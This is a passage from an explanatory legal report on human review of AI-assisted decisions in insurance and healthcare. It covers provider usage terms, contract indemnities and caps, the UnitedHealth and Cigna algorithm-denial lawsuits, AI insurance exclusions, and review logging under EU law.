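Anthropic also exempts internal summaries and research that stop short of a recommendation from the review requirement. An insurer could therefore use Anthropic's model to summarise the stroke patient's record and have an employee decide from the summary. If the summary omitted the physiotherapist's note, the model would have influenced the refusal without triggering the requirement.

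Google's December 2024 policy prohibited automated decisions made "without human supervision" that materially harm people's rights in areas such as healthcare and insurance. A person on the loop might satisfy that wording, since supervision does not necessarily mean approving each decision.

### What the terms can shift

A customer that breaks these rules may lose access to the model. It also weakens its case if it later sues the provider over a bad output, because the provider can reply that the customer had agreed to check outputs. If an injured patient claims the provider was careless, the provider can use the same clause as evidence that it was not, though a court may ask whether the provider had reason to think customers were checking.

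Anthropic's current policy makes the qualified person on the customer's side responsible for whether the advice or decision is accurate and suitable, while an older version made "your business" responsible. A nurse or claims reviewer has usually not signed the provider's contract, so the new wording does not by itself make them owe a patient anything, and it does not release their employer from vicarious liability. But an employer could copy the wording into a job description and use it to discipline a reviewer who never had time to read the files.

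These terms cannot remove the patient's claim, because she has not agreed to them. The law also limits the liability that companies can exclude in contracts with people who do sign. In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and allows it to exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives no effect to terms that exclude a maker's liability to an injured person. American rules vary by state, but many courts refuse to enforce exclusions that cover gross negligence or deliberate harm. Two businesses can usually still agree which of them will finally bear a loss.

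### Warranties, caps and indemnities

A warranty in a supply contract is a promise that something is true, for example that no more than 0.5 percent of a tool's recommended doses are wrong. If the promise is false, the customer can claim damages. A liability cap limits the total that one party can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. An indemnity requires one party to cover certain losses the other suffers.

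Suppose a patient wins $1 million over a wrong dose and collects it all from the hospital. The court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the software company, which the hospital pays $200,000 a year. The hospital's contract with the company determines how much the hospital gets back.

| Contract term | Hospital bears | Software company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on sharing losses | $400,000 | $600,000 |
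| Company's liability capped at one year's fees | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Company indemnifies the hospital for software errors, up to $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Same indemnity, but void if no clinician reviewed the dose, and none did | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the company for doses that no clinician reviewed, and none did | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The fourth row assumes that the ordinary cap applies once the indemnity lapses. The hospital's failure to review then costs it $300,000, whether or not a review would have caught the error. If a doctor glanced at the dose for five seconds, the two companies will argue over whether that was a review. The hospital should ask for the contract to define a review, and for the indemnity to lapse only if a review would have caught the error.

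The hospital could also ask the company to warrant that it has tested how many errors clinicians catch when using its screen. The company designs the screen, so it can do more than the hospital to make errors visible. In a 2023 model bulletin, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents American state regulators, recommended that insurers' contracts with AI suppliers include rights to audit the supplier and require it to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

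If the hospital went bankrupt before paying, the patient could sue the software company for her loss under ordinary liability rules, and the $200,000 cap would not bind her.

### What UnitedHealth promised its members

An insurer may also promise patients human review. A lawsuit now centres on UnitedHealthcare's statement to members of its Medicare Advantage plans that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services" they receive.

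The families of two patients who had died began the case in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, in place of physicians, to decide how much care to pay for after a hospital stay. The program compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care they will need. The plaintiffs also allege that employees had to follow its estimates or risk losing their jobs, and that more than 90 percent of refusals were reversed on appeal. (Even if that figure is right, it would not show that 90 percent of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.)

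UnitedHealth denies the allegations. Its subsidiary Optum maintains that nH Predict only supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for bad faith and unfair insurance practices, because federal Medicare law displaces state rules on the same subject. Judge John Tunheim let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, since he could resolve them by reading the insurance documents. He wrote that these were matters of "basic contract principles", according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage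 advances*. The case therefore continued because of UnitedHealth's own description of its process.

The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process. They had alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the final level. A judge has to assume at this stage that such allegations are true, so his ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did either.

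Proving that software made the decisions may not be enough to win substantial damages. UnitedHealth could argue that the broken promise caused the patient no loss because a physician would have refused the same care. The plaintiffs will want evidence of how the program changed decisions, and in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce a lot of it. ArentFox Schiff reports that the order covers documents about nH Predict, some records going back to 2017, and the performance reviews and pay data of the staff who handled these claims. The reviews and pay data could show whether employees were penalized for disagreeing with the program.

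In September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and, in its *Scheduling Order* (2026), extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied liability and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members.

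### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The suit against Cigna concerns doctors who did sign the refusals. Its PxDx process, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If they don't match under Cigna's coverage rules, the claim goes to a medical director, who can approve a refusal. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used this process to refuse over 300,000 requests for payment during two months of 2022, in batches and without opening patients' files. They put the average time at 1.2 seconds per request, which comes to 100 hours of doctors' time for 300,000 refusals.

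The figure comes from a 2023 ProPublica article. Cigna calls the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) and says doctors check the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before they sign. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent.

The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because medical directors used the PxDx algorithm to refuse claims. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and held that the plans' wording required more. Baum and Laux would still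 count the doctor who pushes the button as a human in the loop.

Drozd, too, assumed that the plaintiffs' account was true. He allowed three plaintiffs to claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. Two could also sue under California's unfair competition law, relying on the state's rule that only a clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Three others could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

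The judge dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. They can still challenge Cigna's decision process, even though they have not shown that its decisions were wrong. The clearest remedy is an order to change the process, which could cost Cigna more than paying a few individual bills.

In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties proposed that the plaintiffs seek class certification by 29 October and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

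A company can reduce this risk by describing its review accurately. "A physician reads the medical record before we refuse rehabilitation" is a valuable promise if it is true. But someone has to check that it stays true, because a change to a setting, such as the four-hour time limit described earlier, could break the promise without the legal department knowing.

### Which insurance policy pays

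Companies insure against some of these losses, but different policies cover different kinds of harm. Professional liability insurance, which includes doctors' malpractice cover, pays for claims that someone performed a professional service carelessly. It would ordinarily cover a doctor who approved a wrong dose, whether a colleague or a computer suggested it. Product liability cover, often part of a general business policy, pays for injury and property damage caused by a company's products. Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches, ransomware and the resulting disruption, so it usually would not cover a wrong dose from a system that nobody hacked.

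The software company may be uninsured for bodily injury linked to its professional services or AI. Its professional policy may cover a customer's financial losses but exclude bodily injury, while its general policy may cover bodily injury but exclude professional services or AI.

Many older policies do not mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders unsure what they have agreed. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, wrote new generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which became available in the United States in January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. Other versions apply only to defamation and similar harms, or only to a company's products and completed work. Insurers can choose whether to add the exclusions.

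Human review may not restore coverage under a policy that excludes generative AI. American courts often interpret "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer could argue that an injury arose out of generative AI even though a doctor approved the output. The type of AI may matter more than whether a person reviewed its output. A chatbot that drafts treatment advice is clearly generative, but a program that only calculates a risk score may not be. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

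Contracts can create another gap in coverage, because many liability policies exclude obligations that a company would not have had without signing a contract. If the patient in the last row of the earlier table instead collected her $1 million from the software company, that company could demand it all from the hospital under the indemnity. The hospital would have owed $400,000 even without the indemnity, but its insurer may refuse to pay the other $600,000.

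Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018, including policies that pay when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched liability cover for AI failures with Lloyd's underwriters in 2025. Both assess the AI before insuring it, but if the system's safety depends on a human reviewer, the insurer also needs to know how many errors the reviewer catches.

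### Whether insurers check the reviewer

There is little public evidence on how often insurers ask about human review of AI, or whether they check the answers. In other lines of insurance, they commonly ask about safeguards in an application form and investigate thoroughly only after a large claim. If they find a false answer then, the customer can lose its cover.

In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers alleged that the company had used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. A hospital that states on a form that a clinician reviews every AI output could face the same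 problem if some outputs take effect without review.

English law is usually less drastic when the customer's mistake was not deliberate or reckless. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer that would have sold the policy at a higher premium can reduce its payment in proportion. Suppose it charged a hospital £30,000 but would have charged £50,000 had it known that nobody checked doses at night. It could then pay 60 percent of a claim, leaving the hospital to cover £400,000 of a £1 million loss.

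If insurers tested a company's human reviewers before setting its premium, the company would have a reason to improve its review process. Without such a test, an insurer that relied on a ticked box confirming human review would charge the same for careful review as for rubber-stamping.

### A liability pledge as evidence of good review

A customer, like an insurer, cannot tell from an AI-assisted report whether the provider has people capable of catching errors in it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) proposes that a provider could show this by pledging to pay a large sum if its work fails. A provider with weak reviewers would avoid the pledge because it would expect to pay out often.

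The pledge has to be larger than the loss, because customers cannot always prove a failure. Suppose a failed report costs the customer $100,000 and the customer can prove half of all failures. The pledge must then be at least

$100,000 ÷ 0.5 = $200,000

for the customer to break even on average. If the customer checks reports with the same AI model that the provider used to write them, it will tend to miss the same errors. If this reduced the share of provable failures to 40 percent, the pledge would have to be $250,000.

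The provider must also have the money to honour the pledge, and a court must be willing to enforce it. Many legal systems refuse to enforce agreed payments that go far beyond compensation. English courts have been more flexible since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), which allows such a payment unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer suggests that keeping capable human reviewers could be such an interest, but knows of no court that has accepted this.

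In the model, courts recognise the interest only if pledges already distinguish good providers from bad ones, and pledges can do so only if courts enforce them. The market can therefore settle in one of two states, with either large enforceable pledges or ordinary compensation. A long and deep withdrawal of insurance, such as the 2026 exclusions might cause, could push the market into the second state, where it might stay after insurers returned.

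These results depend on strong assumptions. Bauer calibrated the model from legal sources and earlier theoretical work, and did not estimate how real courts or customers behave. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but not whether the assumptions are realistic. A pledge about results may also reveal less about reviewers than Bauer hopes, because a provider with excellent software and no capable reviewers might make the same pledge just as safely. Bauer declares a business interest as the founder and managing director of a compliance advisory firm who has also written a commercial book that draws on this research.

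### What a useful log contains

A company may have to prove what its reviewer did when it defends a lawsuit, claims on its insurance or enforces an indemnity. An entry that reads "approved by J. Smith, 10:08" proves very little. A useful log also records what the reviewer saw, for how long, what they decided and why, and whether they had the authority to decide otherwise. The example below shows what an insurer might record for the stroke patient.

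| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 21 days of inpatient rehabilitation |
| AI output | Refuse (software version 4.2) |
| Shown on screen | Recommendation, one-page summary, link to the 180-page medical record |
| File open | 10:02:10 to 10:08:30 |
| Pages opened | Physiotherapist's note, page 42 |
| Decision | Refusal approved |
| Reason | "Walks 50 metres unaided. Therapy at home is enough. See page 42." |
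| Reviewer | Rehabilitation physician, able to reverse refusals without a supervisor's consent |

By itself, this entry is good evidence of care. A qualified physician spent over six minutes on the file, opened the most relevant note and gave a reason that anyone can check. If page 42 confirms that the patient could walk 50 metres unaided, the insurer has strong evidence against a claim that nobody reviewed the file. But if the page records that she walked five metres with two people supporting her, the entry proves that the physician misread it or did not read it.

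Suppose the patient's lawyer then obtains the rest of that morning's log. It shows that the physician approved 38 other refusals while this file was open, which leaves less than ten seconds for each. The same reason, including "see page 42", appears in 212 other files that week. The entry had seemed to prove care, but it is now some of the best evidence of rubber-stamping because the repetition shows that the physician's reasons were not about the patients.

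An insurer that keeps such a log should therefore review it before any legal dispute. Adding the rate at which physicians catch planted errors would make the log more informative, because it would show whether their time on screen helps them find mistakes. The insurer also has to preserve the version of the summary that the physician saw, because a later update could make a past decision look better or worse than it was. These records contain medical information and detailed data on employees' work, so the insurer needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

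### Logging duties and disclosure

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties start with the others for high-risk systems, in December 2027 or August 2028.

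Article 12 mostly covers logging what the system did. It expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A bank's log could therefore comply with the Act without showing whether its loan officer opened any documents. Six months is also a short time to keep logs compared with the time people have to sue. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and may be able to claim up to ten years after the product went on the market. A company that deletes its review logs after six months may therefore lack the evidence to defend itself against a later claim.

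Under Article 9 of the directive, a person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a long machine-generated log. A defendant that fails to disclose risks a presumption that its product was defective. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant.

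The duty to disclose evidence applies to the parties in a product liability claim, but someone else may hold the best evidence. If a patient sues the maker of a tool that reads brain scans, Article 9 could give her the maker's test results and any logs it holds. It would usually not cover the hospital's record of how long the radiologist looked at her scan, unless the hospital was also a defendant under the directive. She would otherwise have to get that record through national procedure or data protection law, or from the maker if its contract had required the hospital to send it a copy.
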